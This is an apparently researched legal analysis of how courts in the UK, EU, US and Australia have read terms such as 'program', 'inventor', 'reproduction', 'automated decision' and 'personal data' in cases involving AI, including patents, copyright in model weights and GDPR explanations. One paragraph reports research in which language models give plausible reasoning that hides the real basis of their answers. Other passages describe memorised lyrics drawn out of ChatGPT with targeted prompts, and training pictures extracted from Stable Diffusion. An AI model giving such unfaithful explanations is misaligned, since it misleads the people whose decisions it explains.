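Judges can narrow functional wording in this way because every patent has to describe how to build the invention. The AI Act also defines an AI system by function, as a machine-based system that infers how to generate outputs, but it contains no such description to which a judge could limit the definition. A company that wants a narrower reading will need to find support elsewhere in the Act. The same is true of SB 53, although a California judge could still hear engineers explain how they use a word such as "training".

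### What *Recentive v. Fox* treated as inherent in machine learning

Recentive Analytics owned four patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and to decide which television stations show which programmes. It sued the broadcaster Fox, which argued that the patents claimed an abstract idea. Under *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), a US patent on an abstract idea is invalid unless the claims add something inventive. The trial judge granted Fox's motion to dismiss, and the Federal Circuit affirmed in April 2025.

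Recentive admitted that it had not improved the underlying algorithms but argued that its use of them was new, because the software trained repeatedly on selected data about past events and revised its schedules as conditions changed. Judge Timothy Dyk held that these features are part of any machine learning. He concluded that Recentive had only applied generic machine learning in a new setting, which nobody can patent without disclosing an improvement to the machine learning itself.

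*Recentive* is weak authority in other disputes for what machine learning always involves. The case ended before any expert testified, and Dyk took his description largely from Recentive's patents and brief, where the company said that machine learning necessarily includes iterative training. His remark about adjusting to changes in real time is also too general. It fits a scheduling tool that receives new data every day, but the weights of most language models stay fixed while people use them.

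### *Emotional Perception*: a neural network is a program

The British company Emotional Perception AI applied for a patent on a system that recommends music and other media files. Ordinary recommenders rely on categories such as "rock" or "classical", but this one looks for a file that will produce a similar emotional response. Hogan Lovells' *UK Court of Appeal decides artificial neural networks fall within an exclusion* explains that the training data linked tracks to descriptions such as "happy" or "sad". The network receives only measurable physical properties of each recording. During training, software adjusts the network's weights so that it places tracks with similar descriptions closer together. The weights stay fixed after training. The system then measures a track that the user likes and recommends one that the network places near it.

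Article 52 of the European Patent Convention, which the UK's Patents Act 1977 follows, excludes "programs for computers" from patenting, but only "as such". Whether the exclusion applied depended on what a neural network is, and the answer changed at every level of appeal. Klos (2026) gives the dates of the decisions.

| Date | Who decided | Is the network a program for a computer? | Does the exclusion apply? |
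|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Hearing officer, UK Intellectual Property Office (UKIPO) | Yes | Yes |
| November 2023 | High Court | No | No |
| July 2024 | Court of Appeal | Yes, in the form of its weights and biases | Yes |
| February 2026 | Supreme Court | Yes, the network as a whole | No, because the claims involve hardware |

The High Court judge, Sir Anthony Mann, thought that nobody had programmed the trained network in the relevant sense. The patent blog Tufty the Cat, in *Emotional Perception at the Court of Appeal* (2024), took him to mean that a program needs a human author, whereas training generates a network, and called the judgment "deeply flawed". The judgment led the UKIPO to announce eight days later, in *Examination of patent applications involving artificial neural networks (ANN)* (2023), that it was changing how its examiners treated neural networks under the exclusion.

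The Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion. It defined a computer as "a machine which processes information", which made the network itself a computer. Lord Justice Birss then found that the network's weights were the program, describing them as "a set of instructions for a computer to do something" (quoted in Kluwer Patent Blog's *An emotional roller coaster*, 2024).

In the Supreme Court, the company argued that a computer needs a central processing unit (CPU) that carries out a sequence of logical instructions, and that a neural network has no such sequence. A network built in hardware has no CPU. The company said that a network simulated on an ordinary computer works the same way, so the law should treat it the same way. The Comptroller, who heads the UKIPO, replied that the weights and biases (further adjustable numbers, which the network adds to its weighted inputs) are instructions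 to the machine for performing a task.

The justices accepted neither the company's definition of a computer nor the Court of Appeal's. NIPC Law's *Emotional Perception AI Ltd v Comptroller in the Supreme Court* (2026), a barrister's account of the judgment, lists devices that would have counted as computers under the Court of Appeal's wording: a basic oven, a smoke detector, a record player with a volume control and an old-fashioned jukebox. These devices take in information and respond to it, but nobody uses them to perform computations.

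The UK Supreme Court found the company's definition too narrow because it described only the computers that are common today. According to the court's own summary of its judgment, *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), the definition would have excluded old analogue computers and the quantum computers that engineers are now developing. It would also have tied an international treaty to one technology. The justices therefore interpreted "program" as a set of instructions that a computer of any kind can follow to manipulate data in a desired way.

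The justices then applied this definition to the network, which takes in numbers, performs mathematical operations on them layer by layer, and outputs numbers. They reasoned that the network is not itself a kind of hardware, because engineers can run the same network on many kinds of machine. It is a set of instructions to the machine, which is the computer. This reasoning is better than the Court of Appeal's, because a list of weights is useless to a machine without the arrangement of neurons the weights belong to.

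According to the headnotes in IPPT's *Artifical Neural Networks are “programs for computers* (2026), a neural network is still a program even if a manufacturer fixes its weights permanently in a circuit and sells thousands of identical chips. It is also still a program when software produced its instructions through training. The justices saw no reason to distinguish instructions that a computer creates from those that a person writes, so they rejected the High Court's view.

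The definition is unclear about devices that contain computers. The justices excluded smoke detectors because nobody uses them for computation, but a modern smoke detector may contain a small chip that runs a trained network. Presumably the chip is a computer and the detector only contains one, so a judge would have to decide which parts of the device belong to the computer.

The company lost the argument about what a neural network is but still won its appeal. For about twenty years, British judges had followed *Aerotel v Telco* (2006), identifying what the invention added to existing knowledge and checking whether that contribution lay only in excluded matter. The European Patent Office (EPO) had rejected this approach and asks only whether the claim involves some hardware, however ordinary, because a program that needs hardware is no longer a program "as such". The justices adopted the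 EPO's approach, since British courts should follow its boards' interpretation of the treaty unless convinced that it is wrong. The company's claims met this test because they mentioned a database, a communications network and a user's device, and a neural network can in any case run only on hardware.

The justices called this a "very low hurdle". The application has gone back to the UKIPO's hearing officer, who must first set aside any features that do not contribute to the invention's technical character. The officer then decides whether what remains is new and inventive, so the company may still not get its patent.

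A European or Californian judge interpreting "machine-based system" would probably also refuse to limit the words to familiar hardware, so a developer could not escape the AI Act or SB 53 by running its model on a new type of chip. That would be consistent with *Duguid*, because the definition in that case named a particular technique, the number generator, while neither AI definition names any hardware. This forecast would be weaker if there were evidence that the drafters had a certain kind of machine in mind, or if a definition named one.

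The ruling is also likely to matter in English contract disputes. If a company buys a licence to a supplier's "software" and the parties later disagree about whether that includes the model, an English judge would probably rely on *Emotional Perception* and decide that it does. That outcome would be much less certain if the contract defined software as source code and object code, because a trained network is neither in the usual sense. The ruling does not give anyone copyright in model weights, since copyright in a program has its own requirements, including originality.

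### Why a machine cannot be an inventor

In *Emotional Perception*, a machine's output could qualify as a program because the word "program" does not refer to who wrote it. But "inventor" refers to a maker, and the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested whether that maker could be an AI system. He applied for patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light, naming a system called DABUS as the sole inventor of both.

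In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit held that an AI system cannot be an inventor under the US Patent Act, which defines an inventor as "the individual" who invented or discovered the subject matter. Ten years earlier, in a case about a law for victims of torture, the Supreme Court had held that "individual" ordinarily means a human being. Judge Leonard Stark found nothing in the Patent Act to suggest otherwise. Another section requires inventors to swear that they believe "himself or herself" to be the original inventor, and Congress did not add "itself". Stark wrote that the court did not need to consider the nature of invention or the rights of AI systems, because the Act's definition was enough to decide the case.

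The UK's Patents Act defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention, with no equivalent of the word "individual". In *Thaler v Comptroller-General* (2023), Lord Kitchin reached the same result from the surrounding provisions, which treat the inventor as a person who can hold rights and pass them on. Thaler also argued that he owned the inventions because he owned DABUS, as the owner of a cow owns its calf. Lord Kitchin answered that this rule concerns physical property, and an invention is not a physical thing.

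Neither court found that DABUS lacked autonomy. The British justices assumed, as Thaler maintained, that it had produced the inventions by itself, and he lost because of that assumption. Kitchin remarked that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a sophisticated tool. The decisions are therefore poor authority for a company that wants to show that its agent is not "autonomous" under the AI Act or SB 53. They are similar to *Amazon v. Perplexity*, where the Ninth Circuit held that software is not a "whoever". In all three cases the statute used a word for a person, so the judges did not have to assess what the machine could do.

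### *Getty Images v Stability AI*: no copy in the weights

In November 2025, two courts ruled within a week of each other on whether model weights contain copies of the works used in training. The High Court in London ruled first, in a case brought by the photograph agency Getty Images against Stability AI. Getty alleged that the company had used Getty's pictures without permission to train Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures.

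Little of Getty's case was left by the end of the trial. Getty withdrew its claim about training because it had no evidence that any of the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). It then had to rely on section 27(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, under which an imported "article" is an "infringing copy" if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. According to Faegre Drinker's *First Major Judgment on How UK Copyright Law Applies to Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Getty argued that the model met this test because Stability had copied Getty's pictures to make it, which would have been unlawful in the UK. Getty did not argue that the model stores the pictures.

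Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed with Getty that an "article" could be an electronic copy. Stability had argued that the word meant a physical object, which downloaded weights are not. She explained that, on that reading, authors would lose protection whenever somebody dealt in copies electronically (quoted in Wiggin, 2025). Managing IP's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI* identifies the underlying principle as "always speaking", under which judges apply an old statute to technology that did not exist when Parliament passed it.

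Getty lost its argument that Stability's model was an "infringing copy". The judge, Joanna Smith, held that an infringing copy has to be a copy, and that the copies Stability made while building the model were irrelevant. Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) quotes her description of the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". An earlier case, *Sony v Ball* (2004), had treated a memory chip as an infringing copy although it held parts of a video game only briefly. She distinguished that case because the chip had contained a copy, even if briefly, whereas the weights never had.

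Her finding that the weights had never stored a copy is broader than the research supports. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got an early version of Stable Diffusion to regenerate about a hundred of its training pictures almost exactly, mostly ones that appeared many times in the data. That is a tiny fraction of the training set, and Getty did not rely on such pictures. Her finding is best read as a conclusion about the evidence at this trial. Other claimants could still prove that a particular picture is stored in a model.

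### *GEMA v OpenAI*: lyrics in the weights

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. The Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), concerns GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The court recorded that OpenAI had trained both models on all nine texts.

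GEMA's lawyers collected the evidence by asking ChatGPT for the lyrics of each song by title, and then for its chorus and verses. For some requests they used customised versions of ChatGPT, with web search turned off and instructions to act as experts who could reproduce all lyrics correctly. The chatbot returned the lyrics with some alterations. The judges compared its output with the originals and concluded that the texts were too long and complex for the resemblance to be chance. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the judges also noted that the model often gave the next fragment of a memorised text a probability close to 100%.

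OpenAI's defence resembled the finding in *Getty*. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports OpenAI's argument that its models' parameters reflect patterns from the whole of the training data and do not store particular texts. GEMA responded by distinguishing the model from the system around it. It said that the trained model always calculates the same probabilities for the same input. According to GEMA, the variation users see comes from a later step, in which the surrounding software picks a word partly at random, and OpenAI could switch that step off.

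Section 16 of the German Copyright Act gives authors control over reproduction, and it must conform to an EU directive that covers reproduction "by any means and in any form". In German law a reproduction needs a physical fixation that can make the work perceptible to people, directly or indirectly. The judges held that weights on a server met this test. Nobody had to identify a separate set of data in the model for each song, because a work can be fixed even if training has broken it up into parameters. PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025) adds that the judges did not consider the model's use of probability values an obstacle.

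OpenAI also relied on the exception for text and data mining, which permits copying texts to analyse them automatically. The court accepted that this covers copies made while assembling training data. It does not cover lyrics that remain in the finished model, because keeping them there does not prepare them for analysis. The court also held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the chatbot's answers. It said that a user who provokes an output might be responsible for it, but that simple requests like these did not amount to provocation.

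German scholars disagree about the ruling. Förster (2026) cites Hofmann, who finds it convincing at its core, and Peukert, who objects that a model's parameters do not represent any specific work. Wyczik's guest post *Lost in (incidental) memorization* argues that the judges stretched "reproduction" well beyond its purpose and undermined the exception for data mining. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* criticizes some of the court's language but accepts the result, arguing that courts have long treated compressed files and thumbnails as reproductions although they look nothing like traditional copies.

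Peukert's objection correctly describes most parameters, each of which contributes to countless different outputs. It is less convincing as an argument about copyright, which has never required every part of a storage medium to belong to one work. It matters more how much of the text comes from the model and how much from the prompt. If a user had to type half of the song to get the other half, the evidence of a copy would be much weaker. A title and a plain request contain almost none of the lyrics, so the words must have come from the model.

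The same chamber went further on 31 July 2026 in *GEMA v Suno*, a case about a music-generating service. Suno's software had cut recordings into segments of 10 to 50 milliseconds and deliberately discarded detail. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that the judges still found a reproduction, and compared the model with the MP3 and JPEG formats, which also discard detail. The judges compared the music themselves and refused Suno's applications for expert evidence, which makes the decision easier to attack on appeal, at least on the facts.

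### Different facts or different law?

| | *Getty Images v Stability AI* | *GEMA v OpenAI* |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Photographs | Lyrics of nine songs |
| Question for the court | Is an imported model an "infringing copy"? | Is a memorised text a "reproduction"? |
| Key statutory words | "article" and "infringing copy" | reproduction "by any means and in any form" |
| Evidence of copies in the weights | None; Getty did not argue that the model stored its pictures | Recognisable lyrics in answer to simple requests |
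| Finding about the weights | Learnt patterns that never contained a copy | A physical fixation of the lyrics |
| Appeal | To the Court of Appeal, with the judge's permission | To the Higher Regional Court of Munich |

The facts explain most of the difference between the London and Munich rulings. TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI* quotes the judgment in which Joanna Smith dismissed the claim against a model "which does not store or reproduce any Copyright Works". British law defines copying to include storing a work "in any medium by electronic means", so GEMA's chat transcripts would have raised a question for her that Getty's evidence did not. Getty would probably have lost in Munich with the evidence it brought to London, because the German judges inferred a copy from the match between output and original.

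The two courts may still differ on the law. The Munich judges asked whether the work can be recovered from the model, while Joanna Smith asked what the weights are and concluded that they are learnt patterns. A memorised song is also a learnt pattern, and her judgment does not settle whether a pattern specific enough to reproduce the song counts as storage. An English court with good evidence of memorisation would probably hold that it does, since she readily extended "article" to electronic copies. Expert evidence that the prompts supplied much of the text would count against that finding.

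American courts have not settled the question either. In *Andersen v. Stability AI* (2024), Judge William Orrick refused to dismiss the allegation that Stable Diffusion itself contains artists' works. At that stage he had to assume that the alleged facts were true, and he concluded that the allegation could proceed even if the works were present only as mathematical representations.

The appeals may not reconcile the English and German positions. In December 2025 Joanna Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which she said had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" and other software, according to Tobitt. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the Court of Appeal hearing. Getty argues that an infringing copy need not contain a copy. If it wins, English law will be stricter than the Munich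 ruling in one respect, because a company could infringe by importing a model that has memorised nothing, provided the company knew or had reason to believe that the model was an infringing copy.

The OpenAI case was still under appeal in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI*. The Munich judges had decided it without asking the CJEU what "reproduction" means, which HÄRTING's *GEMA wins against OpenAI* called surprising because the German provision implements an EU directive. The appeal judges could still refer the question. In a separate case, an adviser to the CJEU has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot's answers infringe copyright in news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. Such opinions do not bind the CJEU, and a court can hold a company liable for an answer without finding that the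 weights contain a copy.

Whether the unlawful copy is in the model's weights or only in the chatbot's answer matters a great deal to companies that only host or distribute models. A filter that blocks the answer solves the problem if the copy exists only there, but if the weights contain the copy, anyone who stores them has made another one, even if no user ever asks for the song. The Munich judges applied this logic to Suno, whose model was stored on servers in Germany to serve German users, and found that a reproduction had taken place in Germany. A developer that publishes its weights for download would face the same argument for every server in Germany that holds them.

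## How have courts read "automated decision", "logic involved" and "personal data"?

If a model's weights can contain a song, they can presumably also contain someone's home address. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which took effect in 2018, governs such personal data. It also regulates decisions made by software, and the CJEU has had to interpret several of its technical terms. Those judgments are a good guide to how the same court will read the AI Act.

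Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

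Article 15(1)(h) also gives people the right to ask a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use their data, whether it makes such decisions about them. If it does, it must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and expected consequences.

### A credit score as a "decision": *SCHUFA*

SCHUFA, a German company, sells credit scores to lenders. It estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan from the past behaviour of a group of people with similar characteristics. After SCHUFA supplied negative information about a woman whom the court papers call OQ, a lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete some that she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weighting, which it regarded as trade secrets. It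 added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

A court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing the score was already an automated decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as *SCHUFA*, the Court of Justice split Article 22 into three conditions and found that the score met all of them:

- **There must be a decision.** The GDPR doesn't define the word. The judges read it broadly because Article 22 covers acts that merely affect someone significantly, and because recital 71 says that a decision "may include a measure". They concluded that the word could cover a calculated probability.
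- **The decision must rest solely on automated processing.** Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was "profiling", which the GDPR defines as using personal data automatically to evaluate someone.
- **It must have legal or similarly significant effects.** The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases if the score is too low.

The judges then considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, because it would not have decided anything. The bank would have to explain the decision to OQ but generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score. The judges said this would leave a "lacuna in legal protection" and allow companies to circumvent Article 22.

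The judges presented the gap as confirmation of a reading they had already reached from the text. It probably influenced them more than that, because few people would call a probability a decision, and the wording of Article 22 fits a bank's refusal at least as well. The Wiesbaden court had also centred its referral on the argument about the gap.

The ruling treats the score itself as the decision if the lender nearly always follows it, so a bank clerk's signature on the refusal doesn't take the score outside Article 22. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, points out that the CJEU relied on the referring court's description of how banks use the scores. The judges did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score before it becomes a decision. The same score could therefore be a decision when one bank buys it but not when another does, and SCHUFA may not know how each bank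 uses it.

### When human review is only a formality: Uber and Ola

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had considered the word "solely" eight months earlier, in three linked cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One concerned four drivers, three in the UK and one in Portugal, whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said that software only flagged suspected fraud, and that staff on its risk team in Kraków then investigated each case themselves.

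The lower court had accepted that argument, but the appeal judges rejected it. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary, they held that Uber had not shown the investigations to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Nobody from Uber had spoken to the drivers, and the company gave no examples or figures of cases in which the team had talked to a suspended driver before deciding whether to make the suspension permanent. Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, notes that the judges therefore treated the decisions as solely automated. Three of the four drivers succeeded, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*; the fourth had not sufficiently shown that Uber was wrong to reject his request.

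The other two cases applied the same rules to less drastic decisions. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands*, the practices that the judges classed as automated decisions included assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and estimating the probability that a driver is committing fraud.

Uber lost largely because it could not prove that its review team changed anything. A company with records of how often its reviewers overruled the software, and why, would have a much better defence. European data-protection authorities had already said in their guidelines that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, which excludes an employee with ten seconds per case and no access to the underlying data. The Dutch rulings don't bind courts elsewhere, but they may interest a Californian judge, since SB 53 uses the phrase "meaningful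 human oversight" in its definition of catastrophic risk.

Uber has been slow to comply. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court ordered it to pay €584,000 for not giving two of the drivers the explanation they were due, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to the drivers' union, ADCU (*Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*). In a Dutch class action registered in 2026, the claimant, WIE International, alleges that Uber's automated pay and allocation of rides violate Article 22 itself, whereas the drivers in the earlier cases mainly sought information. If the new claim succeeds, Uber will have to fit its pricing into one of the three exceptions or change it.

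### A decision without a mind: *Pintarich*

An Australian court took nearly the opposite approach to the word "decision". Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and asked it to cancel the interest. An official typed some details into a computer template. The software produced a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" estimated interest, and the official sent it without reading it. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed money from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later said it had never decided to cancel the interest.

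In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges in the Federal Court of Australia agreed with the tax office. They accepted that the letter naturally meant that the lump sum would settle the whole debt. But they held that a decision to cancel interest required both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of it, and the official had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed that he had no authority to cancel so much.

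Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the majority's idea of a decision "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the letter came out of the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. He also warned that, under the majority's approach, agencies could disown their letters by pointing to what an official had privately thought.

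*Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* (Campbell, 2018) reports that Australia's highest court refused to hear an appeal in October 2018 because it had too little prospect of success.

*Pintarich* is a weaker precedent for AI cases than it looks. The software was a mail-merge template, and the majority accepted that their general description of a decision might not apply to every issue. They were also answering a different question, whether an official had used a power that Parliament gave to a person. Their test requires human thought, so it could not work for Article 22 of the GDPR, because under it no fully automated decision would count as a decision and the article would protect nobody.

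The test could still cause trouble where a statute gives a power to a named official and an agency hands the work to an AI system, because a favourable answer from the system might not count. Legislatures can prevent this. Kerr cited an Australian law on business names that already lets computer programs make decisions on an agency's behalf.

### What "logic involved" requires: *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

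A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and gave her a score that suggested very good credit. The Vienna court enforcing her right to information appointed an expert, who said she needed the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other people's scores for comparison.

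In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice began interpreting the GDPR's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" by comparing translations. Some versions require useful or relevant information, others stress its importance, and the English "meaningful" can suggest that it is both intelligible and of some value. The court held that these meanings complement each other, whereas an American judge might have looked for the best one. For "logic", it combined the Czech version's word for procedure with the Polish version's word for principles. It concluded that the phrase covers all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which the controller used someone's data to reach a result.

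The explanation must be concise and intelligible because people need it to contest a decision. The judges held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. They suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how far different data about CK would have changed the result. The agency also had to explain why the score it gave her differed from the one that had lost her the contract. A controller cannot avoid giving an explanation by saying that its system is too complicated.

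Handing over a neural network's weights would therefore not satisfy Article 15(1)(h), and a company may not have to hand them over. Engineers can produce the kind of explanation the Court suggested without understanding the network's inner workings, by changing one input at a time and running the model again. For example, they could tell a rejected applicant that an extra €300 of monthly income would have led to approval. But the Court also requires an account of the procedure "actually applied", and a list of such comparisons doesn't fully describe a procedure. If an expert showed that the model relied heavily on a factor the company had left out, a judge would probably find the explanation inadequate.

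It would be risky for companies that use language models for such decisions to let the model write the explanation. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged example questions so that the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A in new questions too, and justified it with reasoning that did not mention the pattern. A company that passed on such reasoning would give its customer an intelligible but false explanation.

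Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied access that would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled out such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The Amsterdam judges had likewise rejected Uber's complete refusal because Uber had not shown that it was necessary and proportionate. An AI developer can therefore still keep its methods from a customer, but only if it persuades an authority or court that has seen them.

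Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a related right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part some high-risk AI systems played in a decision about them. The CJEU will probably interpret Article 86 in line with *Dun & Bradstreet* because their wording and purpose are so similar. A judge could depart from *Dun & Bradstreet* if the AI system only assisted a human, since much of the reasoning behind the decision would then be the human's.

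### When an inference is personal data

These rights apply only to personal data, which the GDPR defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Courts ask whether the information relates to someone, and whether anyone can tell who that person is.

In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam wanted to see his marked script. The CJEU held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data. Information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them, and such information can include opinions and assessments as well as facts. The comments were also the examiner's personal data, because they expressed the examiner's opinion.

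A company's guess about someone therefore usually counts as personal data. *Dun & Bradstreet* confirms that data protection extends to data the controller generates itself, so CK was entitled to see the credit profile the agency had created. A guess can be wrong and still count, since the GDPR's right to have inaccurate personal data corrected would make little sense if inaccurate data fell outside the definition.

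*OT* (2022) concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required certain people to declare their interests. An authority published the declarations online, including the name of a spouse or partner. The CJEU held that such a name can reveal a person's sexual orientation by deduction, so the GDPR's stricter rules for sensitive data applied. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it went further and treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, because a probable inference about the customer's health was enough, even though the customer might be buying for somebody else.

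### Who has to be able to identify the person: *EDPS v SRB*

In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, put Spain's Banco Popular under resolution, an alternative to ordinary insolvency. It wrote down or converted the bank's capital instruments and transferred the shares to Banco Santander. The SRB later invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, with each commenter's name replaced by a random 33-digit code that only the SRB could match to the name.

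Some of the commenters complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, reprimanded the SRB. The EDPS argued that coded data is personal data for everyone as long as a key exists somewhere.

In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the Court of Justice said that the concept of personal data is "not unlimited". It held that coded data may fall outside the definition for a recipient who cannot undo the coding or identify the people by other means, such as cross-checking against other sources. A means of identification doesn't count if the law prohibits it or if it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour. The case concerned the data-protection regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data as the GDPR does, and the Court interprets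 the two alike.

The SRB still lost on the point that had led to the reprimand. Its duty to disclose who would receive people's comments arose when it collected them, and it knew then who had written them. Whether Deloitte could later identify the writers was irrelevant. The judges also held that personal opinions necessarily relate to their author, so the EDPS did not need to analyse each comment. The remaining issues went back to the EU's General Court. Lewis Silkin's *It's nothing personal* (2025), a law firm's analysis, reports that the parties withdrew the case in December 2025 and that the judgment remains binding.

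The CJEU had already treated identifiability as depending on who holds the data in *Breyer* (2016). It found that a website operator held personal data when it stored visitors' changing internet addresses, because it had legal means of getting the names from someone else. The 2025 judgment made clear that, under the same test, a recipient who cannot reasonably identify the people may fall outside the GDPR. To guard against abuse, the data counts as personal if that recipient passes it on to somebody who can reasonably identify them, both for that transfer and for whatever the new recipient does with it.

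### Personal data in model weights

European regulators have disagreed about whether a language model contains personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data-protection authority argued that it does not, because training leaves only fragments of words and mathematical relations between them. The European Data Protection Board, which represents all the national authorities, was more cautious that December, saying that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant.

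The SRB judgment fits the Board's approach better. Its test depends on what a particular holder can realistically find out, and nothing in it suggests that the form of storage matters. If a model reliably gives a private individual's correct address when a user types only the name, the user has already identified the person, and the address must have come from the model. The Munich court reasoned this way about song lyrics, and the CJEU would probably reach the same result for the address because it reads "any information" broadly.

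For most people in the training data, though, their posts changed billions of weights very slightly, and no prompt will reproduce the posts. If extraction would require disproportionate effort, the weights are probably not personal data about them. False statements that chatbots make about real people are an intermediate case. Such a statement is personal data once it appears on the screen, but it doesn't prove that the weights held any information about that person, because the model may have generated it from general patterns.

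The result may also vary between companies. A data centre that stores an encrypted copy of a model and cannot run it has a good argument that it holds no personal data, even if the developer does. A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download has a much weaker argument. In SRB, the court repeated an earlier holding that when a company makes impersonal data available to people who can identify someone from it, the data can become personal for those people and, indirectly, for the company.

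These forecasts assume that the definition of personal data doesn't change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed writing a version of the relative test into the GDPR, and a change in the wording could give developers more freedom. Better evidence about extraction could change the outcome in either direction.

### Does the Court of Justice read broadly to protect people?

The judgments on scoring suggest that the CJEU reads a technical term broadly whenever a narrow reading would leave people unprotected. Its narrower rulings test that idea better. In *YS* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the internal legal analysis of their cases. The Court held that the facts about them in the analysis were personal data, but that the analysis itself was not.

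| Case | Narrow reading on offer | What it would leave the person with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SCHUFA* | Only the lender makes a decision | A right to an explanation that nobody could provide | Broad |
| *Dun & Bradstreet* | A formula is explanation enough | A formula she could not use to contest the decision | Broad |
| *Nowak* | Examination answers are not personal data | No data-protection rights over his own script | Broad |
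| *YS* | Legal analysis is not personal data | The facts in the file, and the usual right to challenge a refusal | Narrow |
| *EDPS v SRB*, on recipients | Coded comments may not be personal data for Deloitte | Full rights against the SRB, which collected them | Narrow |

The pattern holds in a more limited form. The Court has read terms broadly when a narrow reading would have defeated a right that the legislation plainly grants, and it has accepted narrow readings when the person still had someone to hold responsible. This distinction rests on only five cases and is partly a matter of judgment. Nowak, for example, could have asked his examiners for a recheck, but the Court still protected him.

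This pattern also may not carry over to the AI Act. Data protection is a fundamental right under the EU Charter, which pushes the Court towards broad readings of the GDPR. The AI Act protects fundamental rights too, but it is also a product-safety law that aims to support innovation and trade. A company that wants a narrow reading of "infers" could argue that it would leave no gap in protection, because the GDPR still covers the people its software scores. That argument would be strongest on explanations, where the two laws overlap. It would be much weaker on the Act's requirements to test and document a high-risk system before anyone uses it, because the GDPR's rights to an explanation and to human review help people only after the software has made a decision about them.

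## How have courts described AI systems in the first liability suits?

People who say an AI system injured them usually sue under older, more general law, such as negligence, product liability or consumer protection, none of which defines AI. Lawyers therefore argue over how existing legal concepts apply, such as whether a chatbot is a product or whether its maker could have foreseen what it did. How a judge classifies the system determines which rules apply. Courts have ruled on only a few of these questions so far, and most of what is publicly known about the cases comes from complaints, which contain allegations rather than findings.

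### Product, service or speech

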